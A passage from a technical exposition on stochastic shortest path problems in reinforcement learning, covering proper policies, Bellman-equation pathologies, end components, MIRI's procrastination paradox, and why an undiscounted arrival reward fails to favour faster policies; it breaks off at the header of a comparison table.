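With infinitely many actions, policy iteration might never repeat a policy, and a sequence of proper policies might approach an improper one. Most of the 1991 paper's appendix deals with this. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that the costs along such a sequence would be unbounded from some state. Policy iteration never raises costs, so it cannot generate such a sequence.

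Positive step costs also make the conclusion robust to small errors. Hansson and Wahlberg consider a policy whose action in each state may be worse than the best one by up to $\bar e$, when the comparison assumes optimal behaviour afterwards. If $\bar e < c_{\min}$, then $V^*$ falls by at least $c_{\min} - \bar e$ per step on average, so the policy is certain to reach the goal and

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{V^*(s)}{c_{\min} - \bar e}, \qquad V^\pi(s) \le \frac{c_{\min}}{c_{\min} - \bar e}\,V^*(s).$$

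With a step cost of 1, Try is worse than Go by $0.5$, so the formulas bound Try's expected time and expected cost by 2. Both bounds are exact. Wait is worse than Go by 1, which equals the step cost, so its bounds are infinite.

### Contraction

In a discounted problem, the proof is easier because $\mathcal{B}$ is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one application of $\mathcal{B}$. Each step of value iteration therefore multiplies the maximum error by at most $\gamma$. A similar property holds without discounting if every stationary policy is proper and the error in each state is given a suitable weight. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis credit this result to Veinott, who attributed it to A. J. Hoffman.

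MIT OpenCourseWare's proof uses the longest expected time to the goal as the weight. Let $w(s)$ be the greatest expected number of steps that any policy takes from $s$. To see that it is finite, give every step a cost of $-1$. No policy is improper, so the classical conditions hold, and the least expected cost is $-w(s)$. Its Bellman equation implies that for every action,

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') \le w(s) - 1 \le \beta\,w(s), \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\max_s w(s)} < 1.$$

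Measure the distance between two guesses by

$$\|V - V'\|_w = \max_{s \ne g} \frac{|V(s) - V'(s)|}{w(s)}.$$

If this distance is $d$, the guesses differ by at most $d\,w(s')$ in each state $s'$. After one application of $\mathcal{B}$, they differ in each state $s$ by at most $\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,d\,w(s')$, which is at most $\beta d\,w(s)$, so the new distance is at most $\beta d$.

The weights are necessary even in a corridor of two rooms where the agent always steps forward. After one application of the Bellman operator, an error of 1 in the value of the near room becomes an error of 1 in the far room, so the largest error does not shrink. The near room has weight 1 and the far room has weight 2, so the weighted error, which is the error divided by the weight, falls from 1 to $1/2$.

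Discounting is a special case. If the process jumps to the goal with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, then $w(s) = 1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state and $\beta = \gamma$. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, points out that the standard error bounds for discounted problems follow from SSP theory in this way.

If some policy is improper, $\mathcal{B}$ need not be a contraction even when the classical conditions hold. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with one state outside the goal, where staying costs 1 and leaving costs 2. Writing $x$ for the guess in that state,

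$$\mathcal{B}x = \min\{1 + x,\ 2\}.$$

Two guesses below 1 both rise by 1, so the distance between them stays the same in any norm. Value iteration still reaches the correct answer, 2, in one step from 10 and in 12 steps from $-10$. The lower start takes longer because a guess that is much too low makes staying look attractive, and each step corrects the guess by only 1.

Without a contraction, there is no guaranteed rate of convergence. In the ordinary maximum norm, $\mathcal{B}$ never increases the distance between two guesses, but it may leave the distance unchanged. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* therefore relies on the stronger assumption that all policies are proper. Hansen instead starts value iteration from the cost of a proper policy, which is never below the optimal cost. This guess satisfies $\mathcal{B}V \le V$, and so does every later guess. By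 the test in the proof above, every policy that is greedy for one of these guesses is then proper, and Hansen shows that $\mathcal{B}$ behaves like a contraction from such a start.

### Free and paying loops

Bertsekas and Yu use the same one-state problem with general costs to show what happens without the infinite-cost condition. Staying costs $a$ and leaving costs $b$, and the Bellman equation is

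$$V = \min\{a + V,\ b\}.$$

Bertsekas (2016), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, works through every sign of $a$.

| Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Least cost $V^*$ | Optimal behaviour | Finite solutions of the Bellman equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a > 0$ | any $b$ | $b$ | leave at once | $V = b$ |
| $a = 0$ | $b > 0$ | $0$ | stay forever | every $V \le b$ |
| $a = 0$ | $b = 0$ | $0$ | anything | every $V \le 0$ |
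| $a = 0$ | $b < 0$ | $b$ | be sure to leave eventually | every $V \le b$ |
| $a < 0$ | any $b$ | $-\infty$ | stay forever | none |

If $a$ is positive, the classical conditions hold, no matter how small $a$ is or how high the cost of leaving is. With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1000$, staying has a lower total cost than leaving for the first 100,000 steps, but never leaving has infinite total cost, so the agent should leave at once.

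If $a = 0$, the Bellman equation is $V = \min\{V, b\}$, which every number up to $b$ satisfies. Suppose leaving costs 1. If value iteration starts at 5, it moves to 1 and stops there. If it starts at $0.4$ or $-3$, it doesn't move. It gives the true optimal cost of 0 only if it starts at 0. Policy iteration can also miss the optimum. If the initial policy is to leave, its cost is 1, and the improvement step computes the cost of staying as $0 + 1 = 1$. Because the two actions tie, the algorithm may stop, although staying forever costs nothing.

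Now suppose that leaving costs $-1$, which is a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, written as a cost. Leaving is optimal, with $V^* = -1$, but staying for one step and then acting optimally also costs $0 + (-1) = -1$. An agent that always stays is therefore greedy with respect to $V^*$, yet it never collects the reward. Because of this tie, policy iteration can switch from leaving to staying, compute a cost of 0 for staying forever, switch back, and alternate forever.

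Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that if all costs are nonnegative and some optimal policy is proper, $V^*$ is the only nonnegative solution, and every greedy policy with respect to $V^*$ is optimal. This covers the case $a = b = 0$. When costs are nonpositive, a greedy policy may not be optimal, as the case $b = -1$ shows. Value iteration still converges to $V^*$ for nonpositive costs if it starts from zero, according to Bertsekas and Yu. With $b = -1$, it moves from 0 to $-1$ in one step and stays there.

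If $a$ is negative, each further step the agent stays outside the goal lowers its total cost. The Bellman equation has no finite solution, and once the value iteration estimate is low enough, it falls by $|a|$ per iteration forever. This is the stochastic counterpart of a negative cycle in a graph. A cost or reward for leaving does not change this, however large it is.

### The blackmailer's problem

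The compactness condition excludes a different failure, in which every policy is proper but the agent can always find a better one. In the blackmailer's dilemma, where the victim refuses a demand $u$ with probability $u^2$, each demand counts as a cost of $-u$. For a constant demand, the Bellman equation is

$$V = -u + (1 - u^2)\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = -\frac{1}{u}.$$

A blackmailer who always demands 1 collects 1 in total. With a constant demand of $0.1$, the victim pays 100 times on average, for a total of 10. With $0.01$, the victim pays 10,000 times on average, for a total of 100. A smaller positive demand always earns more in total, but a demand of zero earns nothing. The cost of always demanding $u$, which is $-1/u$, therefore has no minimum, and no stationary policy is optimal.

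The set of demands is not compact, because it includes arbitrarily small amounts but not 0. Adding 0 would make the set compact but violate the condition that a policy that never reaches the goal has infinite cost, because a blackmailer who always demands nothing never reaches the goal and has a cost of 0.

Shrinking demands do better than any constant one. MIT OpenCourseWare considers demands of $\gamma/(k+1)$ at steps $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, where $\gamma$ is here a number between 0 and $1/2$ and not a discount factor. The demands add up to infinity, and for $\gamma = 1/4$ the probability that the victim never refuses is

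$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{16(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{\sin(\pi/4)}{\pi/4} \approx 0.90.$$

So the blackmailer's expected gain is infinite, and this policy is optimal even though it usually never reaches the goal.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis have a similar example in which the process ends with probability $u$ instead of $u^2$. Every constant demand $u$ then earns an expected total of 1, since the victim makes $1/u$ payments on average. All stationary policies are optimal, but every $V \le -1$ solves the Bellman equation.

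Compactness alone doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In an example by Bertsekas and Yu, the agent chooses $u$ from $[0, 1]$, incurs a cost of $u$, and moves with probability $\sqrt{u}$ to a second state, from which it reaches the goal and gains 1. If $u$ is positive, the agent needs $1/\sqrt{u}$ attempts on average, so its expected cost is $\sqrt{u} - 1$. This approaches $-1$ as $u$ shrinks but never equals it. At $u = 0$ the agent never moves, and its cost is 0. The infinite-cost condition would exclude this example, because the policy with $u = 0$ is improper but has zero cost.

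### The best proper policy

When waiting is free, the least cost over all policies may not be the number a designer wants. Bertsekas and Yu study the least cost over proper policies instead,

$$\hat V(s) = \inf_{\pi \text{ proper}} V^\pi(s).$$

They keep the compactness condition and the assumption that a proper policy exists, but replace the infinite-cost condition with the weaker requirement that $V^*$ be finite. They then prove that $\hat V$ solves the Bellman equation and that no other solution is at least as high as $\hat V$ in every state. They also prove that value iteration converges to $\hat V$ from any initial guess that is at least as high as $\hat V$ in every state, such as the cost of any proper policy. With finitely many actions, some proper policy has cost $\hat V$.

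In the one-state problem with free waiting, $\hat V = b$. This explains why value iteration from above stopped at 1 when leaving cost 1. It had converged to the cost of the best proper policy and could not reach the lower cost of the improper one. Bertsekas later proved a similar result for infinitely many states and nonnegative costs. He showed that, within a suitable class of functions, $V^*$ is the smallest solution of the Bellman equation and $\hat V$ is the largest. In the example, the nonnegative solutions are the numbers from $V^* = 0$ to $\hat V = 1$.

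The proof adds a small cost $\delta > 0$ to every step outside the goal. The extra $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[T]$ that a proper policy pays vanishes as $\delta$ tends to zero. An improper policy's cost becomes infinite from some state, because the agent pays $\delta$ forever and, since $V^*$ is finite, can't earn enough to make up for it. The new problem therefore satisfies the classical conditions. Let $V^*_\delta$ be its optimal cost and $\pi_\delta$ an optimal proper policy. For every proper policy $\pi$,

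$$\hat V \le V^{\pi_\delta} \le V^*_\delta \le V^\pi + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T].$$

As $\delta$ tends to zero, the right-hand side tends to $V^\pi$. Since $\pi$ can be any proper policy, $V^*_\delta$ tends to $\hat V$.

If waiting costs 0 and leaving costs 1 in the original problem, they cost $\delta$ and $1 + \delta$ in the new one. The agent leaves at once, and its total cost approaches 1 as $\delta$ goes to 0. The method doesn't find the lower-cost policy of staying forever, but this is an advantage for someone who wants the agent to arrive. The method also doesn't fix a problem in which waiting has a negative cost. If $a = -0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, each step of waiting still has a cost of $-0.4$.

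Bertsekas and Yu also use the method to fix policy iteration. They let $\delta$ shrink from one round to the next, which keeps every policy proper and makes the costs converge to $\hat V$. With finitely many actions, the policies are optimal among proper policies after enough rounds. For nonnegative costs, they also show how to transform the problem into an equivalent one that satisfies the classical conditions, so the algorithms find $V^*$ itself.

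Learning algorithms often add a small cost in the same way, and its size matters. Xu and colleagues raise every cost below a small level $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. This adds at most $\varepsilon T_\star$ per run to the measured loss, where $T_\star$ is the optimal policy's longest expected time to the goal. If $T_\star$ is 100 steps and $\varepsilon$ is $0.001$, the added loss is at most $0.1$ per run. Tarbouriech and colleagues point out that a nearly optimal policy for the altered costs has no useful guarantee for the original ones. They compare their result only with policies that aren't too slow, and their algorithm first estimates the time needed to reach the goal, then uses that estimate to choose the added cost.

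The restriction to proper policies also avoids cases where $V^*$ does not solve the Bellman equation. In an example by Bertsekas and Yu, a fair coin sends the agent into one of two endless loops. The costs around one loop are $1, -2, 1$, and around the other $-1, 2, -1$. They define the cost of a policy as the highest level to which its expected running total keeps returning, which is 1 for each loop. Before the coin toss, however, the expected costs of the two loops cancel at every step, so the cost is 0. The Bellman equation would require it to be 1, the average of the two loops' costs. Bertsekas and Yu add an exit to the goal from every state at a cost above 2, so a proper policy exists, but leaving is never worthwhile and the equation still fails.

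### Ruling out only negative cycles

Guillot and Stauffer make weaker assumptions, namely that every state has a path to the goal and that no "transition cycle" has negative cost. They look for the best policy among those with a finite expected number of steps, including policies that depend on the past or choose actions at random.

Their argument treats a policy as a flow. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ before it reaches the goal. The agent must leave each state outside the goal as often as it enters it, except that it starts once in $s_{\text{init}}$. The expected cost is therefore at least the minimum in the linear program

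$$\min_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) - \sum_{s',a} p(s \mid s',a)\,x(s',a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = s_{\text{init}}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

for every state $s$ outside the goal. A transition cycle is a flow that satisfies these equations with 0 on the right-hand side everywhere. It circulates without starting anywhere or reaching the goal, like a cycle in a graph.

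By the main theorem, any flow that satisfies the constraints is a weighted average of the flows of proper deterministic stationary policies, plus a transition cycle. If no transition cycle has negative cost, removing the cycle can't raise the cost. The lowest-cost policy in the average costs no more than the average. So some proper deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy under consideration, including those that use memory or chance.

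In the one-state problem, the constraint is $x_{\text{leave}} = 1$, and $x_{\text{stay}}$ can be any nonnegative number. The cost is $a\,x_{\text{stay}} + b$. If $a$ is positive, the minimum is at $x_{\text{stay}} = 0$. If $a$ is negative, the cost has no minimum. If $a = 0$, the cost is $b$ however long the agent stays, and leaving at once is one of many optimal policies. Staying forever is not among the solutions because its expected number of steps is infinite.

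Guillot and Stauffer show that value iteration converges under their conditions if it starts from high enough values. Policy iteration also converges if it changes an action only when the new one is strictly better. They give a deterministic example in which switching between tied actions turns a proper policy into an improper one. For nonnegative costs, they extend Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to problems with random outcomes.

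Their result depends on considering only policies with a finite expected number of steps. Suppose the agent can leave for free or bet on a fair coin, winning or losing 1 each time. Betting costs nothing on average, so no transition cycle has negative cost, and no policy with a finite expected number of bets makes a profit on average. But an agent that bets until it is 100 ahead is certain to succeed eventually and leave with a total cost of $-100$, although its expected time is infinite. It could aim for any amount, so the expected cost has no lower bound. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) counts the total cost on arrival even when the expected time is infinite, and so needs a stronger condition. The least expected total is finite exactly when no end component lets the agent push its running total below every bound. An algorithm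 can check this condition in polynomial time.

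## Why a reward of one on arrival makes all sure-to-arrive policies equal

The simplest way to tell an agent to reach a goal is to give it a reward of 1 when it arrives and 0 at every other step, without discounting. This gives the agent no incentive to arrive sooner, because every proper policy earns the same total of 1. If the agent can also stay outside the goal without penalty, the usual test for an optimal action may lead it to stay there forever.

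### A policy's value is its probability of arrival

The goal is absorbing, so the agent enters it at most once. A run that reaches the goal earns a total of 1, however late it arrives, and a run that never reaches it earns 0. Values are now expected rewards, so higher is better, and from every state $s$ outside the goal

$$V^\pi(s) = 1 \cdot \Pr(T < \infty) + 0 \cdot \Pr(T = \infty) = \Pr(T < \infty \mid s_0 = s).$$

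The argument requires no assumptions about the policy, so it also covers policies that depend on the past, on time or on chance. A proper policy has $\Pr(T < \infty) = 1$ from every state, and no probability is higher than 1, so every proper policy is optimal. Chang and Bansal directly define the value of a policy as its probability of visiting a target state.

A charge of 1 per step adds up all the tail probabilities $\Pr(T > k)$. The goal reward depends only on their limit,

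$$\Pr(T < \infty) = 1 - \lim_{k \to \infty} \Pr(T > k),$$

so it makes no difference how fast they fall. In the problem with the actions Go, Try and Wait, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | $\Pr(T > k)$ for $k \ge 1$ | Value under the goal reward | Expected arrival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Try at every step | $(1/2)^k$ | $1$ | $2$ |
| Wait 1,000 steps, then Go | $1$ up to $k = 1000$, then $0$ | $1$ | $1001$ |
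| Go with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, otherwise Wait | $1/(k+1)$ | $1$ | $\infty$ |
| Go with probability $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t$, otherwise Wait | $(k+2)/(2k+2)$ | $1/2$ | $\infty$ |
| Wait at every step | $1$ | $0$ | $\infty$ |

The fourth policy has an infinite expected arrival time and still earns as much as Go.

Under any proper policy, the total reward is exactly 1 with probability 1, so the total has the same distribution under all of them, not just the same average. The policies therefore remain tied if a designer looks at the worst 5% of runs, penalises variance or applies a utility function to the total. Raising the reward from 1 to 1,000 does not break the tie either. To separate the policies, the objective has to depend on something besides this total, such as when the reward comes or the costs along the way.

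Even policies that nobody would choose deliberately can be part of the tie. Suppose a finite problem has no dead ends, and the agent picks uniformly at random among the actions at every step. From each state, some sequence of actions has a positive probability of leading to the goal, and the agent has a positive probability of picking those actions. By the path test, the random policy is proper, so it is optimal under the goal reward. On the staircase with 20 steps, the reckless climber needs about 2.1 million attempts and receives the same reward as the careful climber, who needs 20.

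### Where the tie ends

The tie holds only among policies with the same probability of arrival. Suppose the careful and reckless climbers could also use a lift that reaches the top in one step with probability 0.999 and otherwise traps its passenger forever. The lift is worth 0.999 and the stairs are worth 1, so an agent that maximises the goal reward would choose the stairs even if it needed two million attempts. It would accept any delay that made arrival even slightly more likely.

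If no policy is certain to arrive, the best value is below 1, and the policies that attain it are tied. Chang and Bansal give an example with one state outside the goal, from which every action leads either to the goal or to a dead end. Action $a$ reaches the goal with probability $1/2$ and action $b$ with probability $3/4$. Under the goal reward, $b$ is better than $a$ and the state has a value of $3/4$. The SSP problem has no proper policy, and if every step outside the goal costs 1, both actions have infinite expected cost. If the agent could also wait, then waiting any fixed number of steps before taking $b$ would also have a value of $3/4$.

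Chang and Bansal use a different example to separate the two problems when every policy is proper. One action reaches the goal in a single step, and another leads through a chain of $k$ intermediate states. Both reach the goal with probability 1, so both are optimal under the goal reward. With a step cost of 1, the direct action has a total cost of 1 and the chain has a total cost of $k+1$, so only the direct action is optimal. They conclude that the two objectives select different policies, but strictly speaking, the direct action is optimal under both.

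Whenever a proper policy exists and every step outside the goal costs 1, the policy with the least expected cost is certain to arrive, so it is also optimal under the goal reward. A designer can therefore use the step cost to choose among the tied policies without lowering the probability of arrival. The two objectives can conflict only when no policy is certain to arrive.

### The classical condition that fails

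The theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis requires every improper policy to have infinite expected cost, which means an expected total reward of minus infinity, from at least one state. Under the goal reward, every total lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn less than 0. The condition therefore fails in every problem that has an improper policy, though the theorem's other conditions can all hold.

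If every policy is proper, the condition holds trivially and the theorem applies in full. The Bellman equation then has a single solution, with a value of 1 in every state outside the goal, and every policy is optimal. Proper policies therefore tie even when the condition holds. When it fails, a policy that never arrives can also pass the Bellman test for an optimal policy.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis noted in 1991 that their results leave out optimal stopping problems, a well-known class of problems of this type. In these problems, the agent must eventually stop. It incurs no cost until then, and the cost of stopping depends on the state in which it stops. Suppose it can stop immediately at a cost of 3, or move to another state at no cost and stop there at a cost of 5. Stopping immediately is the better of the two, but an ordinary MDP doesn't require the agent to stop, and never stopping has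 a cost of 0.

The usual remedy is to subtract a constant from every stopping cost. If the constant is 10, the two ways of stopping cost −7 and −5, so both are now better than never stopping, and the best stopping place is unchanged. But never stopping still costs 0, which is finite, so the condition fails. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis write that "this seemingly small relaxation of our assumptions invalidates our results". The goal reward has the same structure, with a stopping cost of −1 no matter where the agent enters the goal from.

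### A greedy agent may wait forever

For the state $s$ with the actions Go, Try and Wait, the Bellman equation under the goal reward is

$$V = \max\left\{\,1,\ \ \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V,\ \ V\,\right\}.$$

The term for Try is the average of the other two, so it is never larger than both of them, and the equation reduces to

$$V = \max\{V, 1\}.$$

This is the earlier one-state example with free waiting and a leaving cost of −1, restated in terms of rewards. Every $V \ge 1$ solves the equation, and the true value is 1.

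A solution such as $V = 5$ makes the state worth 5 only because waiting leads back to a state worth 5, and no policy earns that amount. At $V = 5$ the three terms are 1, 3 and 5, so an agent with this estimate strictly prefers to wait. At the correct value, $V = 1$, all three terms equal 1, so a greedy agent may still wait forever and earn nothing.

To see what the Bellman equation leaves out, follow a greedy policy $\pi$ for $k$ steps. The optimal value splits into a part that the agent has already earned and a part that it still expects:

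$$V^*(s) = \Pr(T \le k) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_k)\,\mathbf{1}\{T > k\}\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{T > k\}$ is 1 if the agent is still outside the goal after $k$ steps and 0 otherwise. Under Go, the agent has earned the whole value after one step. Under Try, it has earned $1 - (1/2)^k$ on average after $k$ steps, and the second term is $(1/2)^k$. Under Wait, it has earned 0 and the second term is 1 for every $k$. Being greedy ensures only that the two terms add up to $V^*$ for every $k$. As $k$ grows, the first term tends to $V^\pi(s)$, so a greedy policy is optimal exactly when the second term tends to zero.

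The same calculation identifies the correct solution among the many. Let $V$ be any solution that is nowhere negative. No policy does better for $k$ steps than the Bellman equation allows, so for every policy

$$V(s) \ge \Pr(T \le k) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_k)\,\mathbf{1}\{T > k\}\right] \ge \Pr(T \le k).$$

Letting $k$ grow gives $V(s) \ge \Pr(T < \infty)$, so the true value $V^*$ is the smallest nonnegative solution. This is why value iteration converges to $V^*$ when it starts from zero.

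Because the values are probabilities, we can rule out solutions above 1. This leaves only the correct solution of $V = \max\{V, 1\}$, but false solutions can remain if arrival is uncertain. Suppose the only way out of $s$ succeeds with probability $3/4$ and otherwise leads to a dead end. With Wait available, the equation is $V = \max\{V, 3/4\}$, and every number from $3/4$ to 1 solves it, though only $3/4$ is correct. In both cases, leaving and waiting remain tied even when the correct value is known.

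Forbidding the agent to stand still would not help. In the counterexample that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give, there are two states outside the goal. From one of them, the agent can either leave for the goal or move to the other state, and from the other state it can only move back. In terms of rewards,

$$V(1) = \max\{1, V(2)\}, \qquad V(2) = V(1).$$

The two equations hold whenever both states have the same value and that value is at least 1. An agent that moves back and forth between the two states at every step is greedy with respect to the correct value, but it never arrives. In graph terms, the two moves form a cycle of length zero. The positive-cycle condition for ordinary shortest paths rules out such cycles.

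### Optimal delays with a worthless limit

Let $\pi_N$ be the policy "wait $N$ steps, then go". It arrives at step $N+1$ with certainty, so its value is 1 for every $N$. As $N$ grows, these policies come to agree with endless waiting over any fixed number of steps. Endless waiting is their limit, but its value is 0:

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} V^{\pi_N}(s) = 1, \qquad V^{\text{Wait}}(s) = 0.$$

The value jumps in the same way for an agent that goes with a fixed probability $q$ at each step and waits otherwise. It is 1 for every positive $q$, even one in a billion, and 0 at $q = 0$.

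Waiting one more step therefore never becomes a mistake, because going now and going one step later are both worth 1. Each delay is harmless if the agent eventually goes, but an agent that waits at every step never does. The blackmailer's problem also has a limit policy that earns nothing, but no stationary policy is optimal there. Here many policies are optimal, and a sequence of them can converge to one that earns nothing.

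A known final step would remove the problem. If the run ended at step 100 and the agent could see the clock, waiting at the last chance to go would earn 0 and going would earn 1. Waiting and going would still tie at every earlier step, so the agent might delay until then, but it would arrive. Without a final step, there is no point at which waiting once more is worse than going, so the agent could keep delaying and never arrive.

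### The procrastination paradox

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found the same pattern in 2013 while studying agents that can rewrite their own code. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's report "The Procrastination Paradox" among the results of a workshop that December. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a fuller account in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

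In their example, an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it is fine to do nothing now. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

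Fallenstein and Soares formalise the example with an agent that has a default action, here pressing the button. A separate component of the agent, which they call the suggester, may propose a different action if it can supply a formal proof that this action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the proposed action. Write $U$ for expected utility. Then

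$$U(\text{press}) = 1, \qquad U(\text{wait}) = U(\text{the next version's choice}).$$

If the next version presses, the value of waiting is 1. If it waits, it has a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. If the present agent can assume that whatever its next version proves is true, then waiting is worth at least 1 in both cases, which is what the suggester has to prove.

The argument fails because it assumes that whatever the next version proves is true. Both versions use the same formal theory, so that theory would have to imply that its own theorems are true. It would then also prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would make it inconsistent. If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the proof fails and the agent presses the button. But it also can't justify obviously safe changes to its own code, a difficulty called the Löbian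 obstacle.

In both the paradox and the greedy policy that waits forever, the value of waiting is defined as the value of the next decision, and there is no last decision. If every version of the agent waits, the equation for $U(\text{wait})$ becomes $U(\text{wait}) = U(\text{wait})$, and the Bellman equation for the policy Wait is likewise $V = V$. Any number satisfies both equations, including 1, but the agent receives 0.

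The two agents make different errors, however. The agent in the paradox accepts a proof of the false statement that the button will be pressed. A greedy agent in the MDP need not believe anything false. The optimal value is 1, and an agent that waits one step can still achieve it by behaving optimally afterwards. The greedy agent's mistake is to choose Wait for this reason and then choose Wait again. The MDP example therefore needs neither self-modification nor formal logic.

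Fallenstein and Soares think the paradox does not depend on formal proofs either, since the informal argument requires only enough trust in the reasoning of later versions. They point out that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, is subject to almost the same paradox.

Both examples also depend on how the agent breaks ties. The suggester only has to prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If the agent gave up its default only for something strictly better, the informal argument for waiting would fail, because nothing is worth more than 1. Guillot and Stauffer's version of policy iteration, which changes an action only for a strictly better one, protects an agent in the MDP in the same way if it starts from a policy that arrives.

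Fallenstein and Soares discuss a partial solution that restricts what the agent may trust. It uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove that the next is right about statements that some checkable condition holds up to every time $\ell$, such as "up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world". If such a statement is false, it fails by some finite time. "The button will eventually be pressed" does not have this form, because no finite wait can disprove it. To fit expected utility into the scheme, they use a discounted sum, which the first $\ell$ steps determine up to a remainder that shrinks as $\ell$ grows. The undiscounted goal reward lacks this property, because after a million steps of waiting the final total could still be either 0 or 1.

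### End components and how to collapse them

In larger problems, the places where an agent can wait forever are the end components. Chang and Bansal define an end component as a nonempty set $C$ of state-action pairs with two properties:

- It is closed: if $(s,a)$ is in $C$ and action $a$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$, then $C$ contains some pair $(s', a')$.
- It is strongly connected: the agent can get from any state in $C$ to any other by using only actions in $C$.

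A maximal end component is one that no larger end component contains. The definition uses state-action pairs because the same state can have both an action that keeps the agent in the component and one that can take it out. In the running example, the pair $(s, \text{Wait})$ is an end component by itself. The pair $(s, \text{Try})$ cannot belong to the same end component, because Try can lead to the goal, from which the agent never returns to $s$.

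Under the goal reward, all states in an end component have the same optimal value, because the agent can move from any of them to any other with probability one and the time this takes does not reduce the reward. Suppose two rooms are joined by a corridor. A door in the first room leads to the goal with probability $3/4$, a door in the second leads there with probability $1/2$, and each door otherwise leads to a dead end. Both rooms have value $3/4$, because an agent in the second room can walk to the better door. If each step carried a penalty, the second room would have a lower value than the first.

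Every action in an end component therefore leads only to states of equal value, so every such action is greedy. The tie between going and waiting is one example. If the common value is positive, an agent that takes only these actions is greedy with respect to the correct values but still earns nothing. Chang and Bansal say this is why they can't drop the assumption that there are no end components outside the terminal states, where a run ends in success or failure.

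The standard remedy, which they credit to de Alfaro, is to collapse each maximal end component into a single state. The new state keeps every action that might lead out of the component and drops those that only keep the agent inside it. For the two rooms, this leaves one state with two doors. If a component has no way out, the collapsed state is a dead end with value 0. Finding the components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

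In the running example, collapsing removes Wait and keeps Go and Try. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V = \max\left\{\,1,\ \ \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V\,\right\},$$

and $V = 1$ is its only solution. In the collapsed problem, every policy eventually reaches either the goal or a dead end, so the agent can no longer put off the outcome forever. The Bellman operator is then a contraction in the same weighted sense as in an SSP problem where all policies are proper, and Chang and Bansal's learning algorithm relies on this property.

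A policy for the collapsed problem has to be translated back to the original problem. If it chooses the door in the first room, an agent in the second room must first walk to the first room. The agent can get there because the component is strongly connected, but taking any greedy action is not sufficient in the original problem.

Collapsing end components removes the policies that never arrive but keeps the slow ones, so Go and Try are still tied in the collapsed problem. If the agent on the staircase can only climb carefully or recklessly, even the reckless climber is certain to reach the top. The staircase therefore has no end components outside the goal to collapse, and the reckless climber is still optimal.

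### The robot that does not get better at escaping a maze

A well-known textbook exercise in reinforcement learning illustrates this tie. A designer wants a robot to run a maze and gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. Each run is a separate episode, and the robot learns to maximise its expected total reward. After a while, the designer finds that the robot is not getting better at escaping. The exercise is to explain what is going wrong and whether the designer has really told the robot what to achieve.

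If the maze has no traps and the runs have no time limit, a robot that wanders at random is certain to escape eventually. It earns 1 on its first run, and no later run can earn more. Suppose the maze is a corridor of $n$ rooms with the exit at one end and a wall at the other. At each step the robot moves one room towards the exit or one room away with equal probability, staying in place if it hits the wall. Starting from the room at the far end, it needs $n(n+1)$ steps on average to escape. With 20 rooms that is 420 steps, while a robot that walks straight to the exit needs 20. Both robots earn a total reward of 1, even though the designer sees a large difference between them.

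The correct value of every action in every room is also 1, because the robot can still escape after any wrong turn. Even a robot that knew these values exactly would have no reason to turn towards the exit. Depending on how it broke ties, it could walk back and forth between two rooms forever, which is worse than moving at random. A penalty for each step, or a discount factor, would give the actions different values.

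The robot might also fail to improve because the designer stops each run after a fixed time, before the robot has ever found the exit. It has then received only rewards of 0 and has nothing to learn from. Longer runs or better exploration might help in that case, but not if the robot already escapes every time, because it is then already optimal for the objective it was given.

The same kind of reward works better when success is uncertain. A chess program that receives 1 for a win can learn from it, because a change in play that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60% also raises its expected reward. In a maze with pits the robot can't climb out of, a robot rewarded for escaping would likewise raise its expected reward by avoiding the pits. Once it was certain to escape, finding a shorter route would not raise that reward any further.

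## Objectives that prefer faster arrival

Designers usually break the tie among policies that are certain to reach the goal by discounting the goal reward, penalizing each step, setting a deadline, or restarting the agent after each run and counting its successes per step. If two policies are each certain to arrive at a fixed time, none of these objectives ranks the later one higher. But the objectives can rank policies differently when arrival times are random or the agent may fail to reach the goal.

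Suppose an agent can take one of four routes to the goal:

- The steady route takes exactly 10 steps.
- The variable route takes 1 step or 21 steps, with equal probability.
- The risky route takes 1 step and reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Otherwise the run ends in failure.
- The slow route takes exactly 20 steps.

The table gives the value of each route, with a discount factor of 0.9, a step cost of 0.001 and a deadline of 20 steps.

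| Route | Plain goal reward | Discounted | With step cost | With deadline | Successes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
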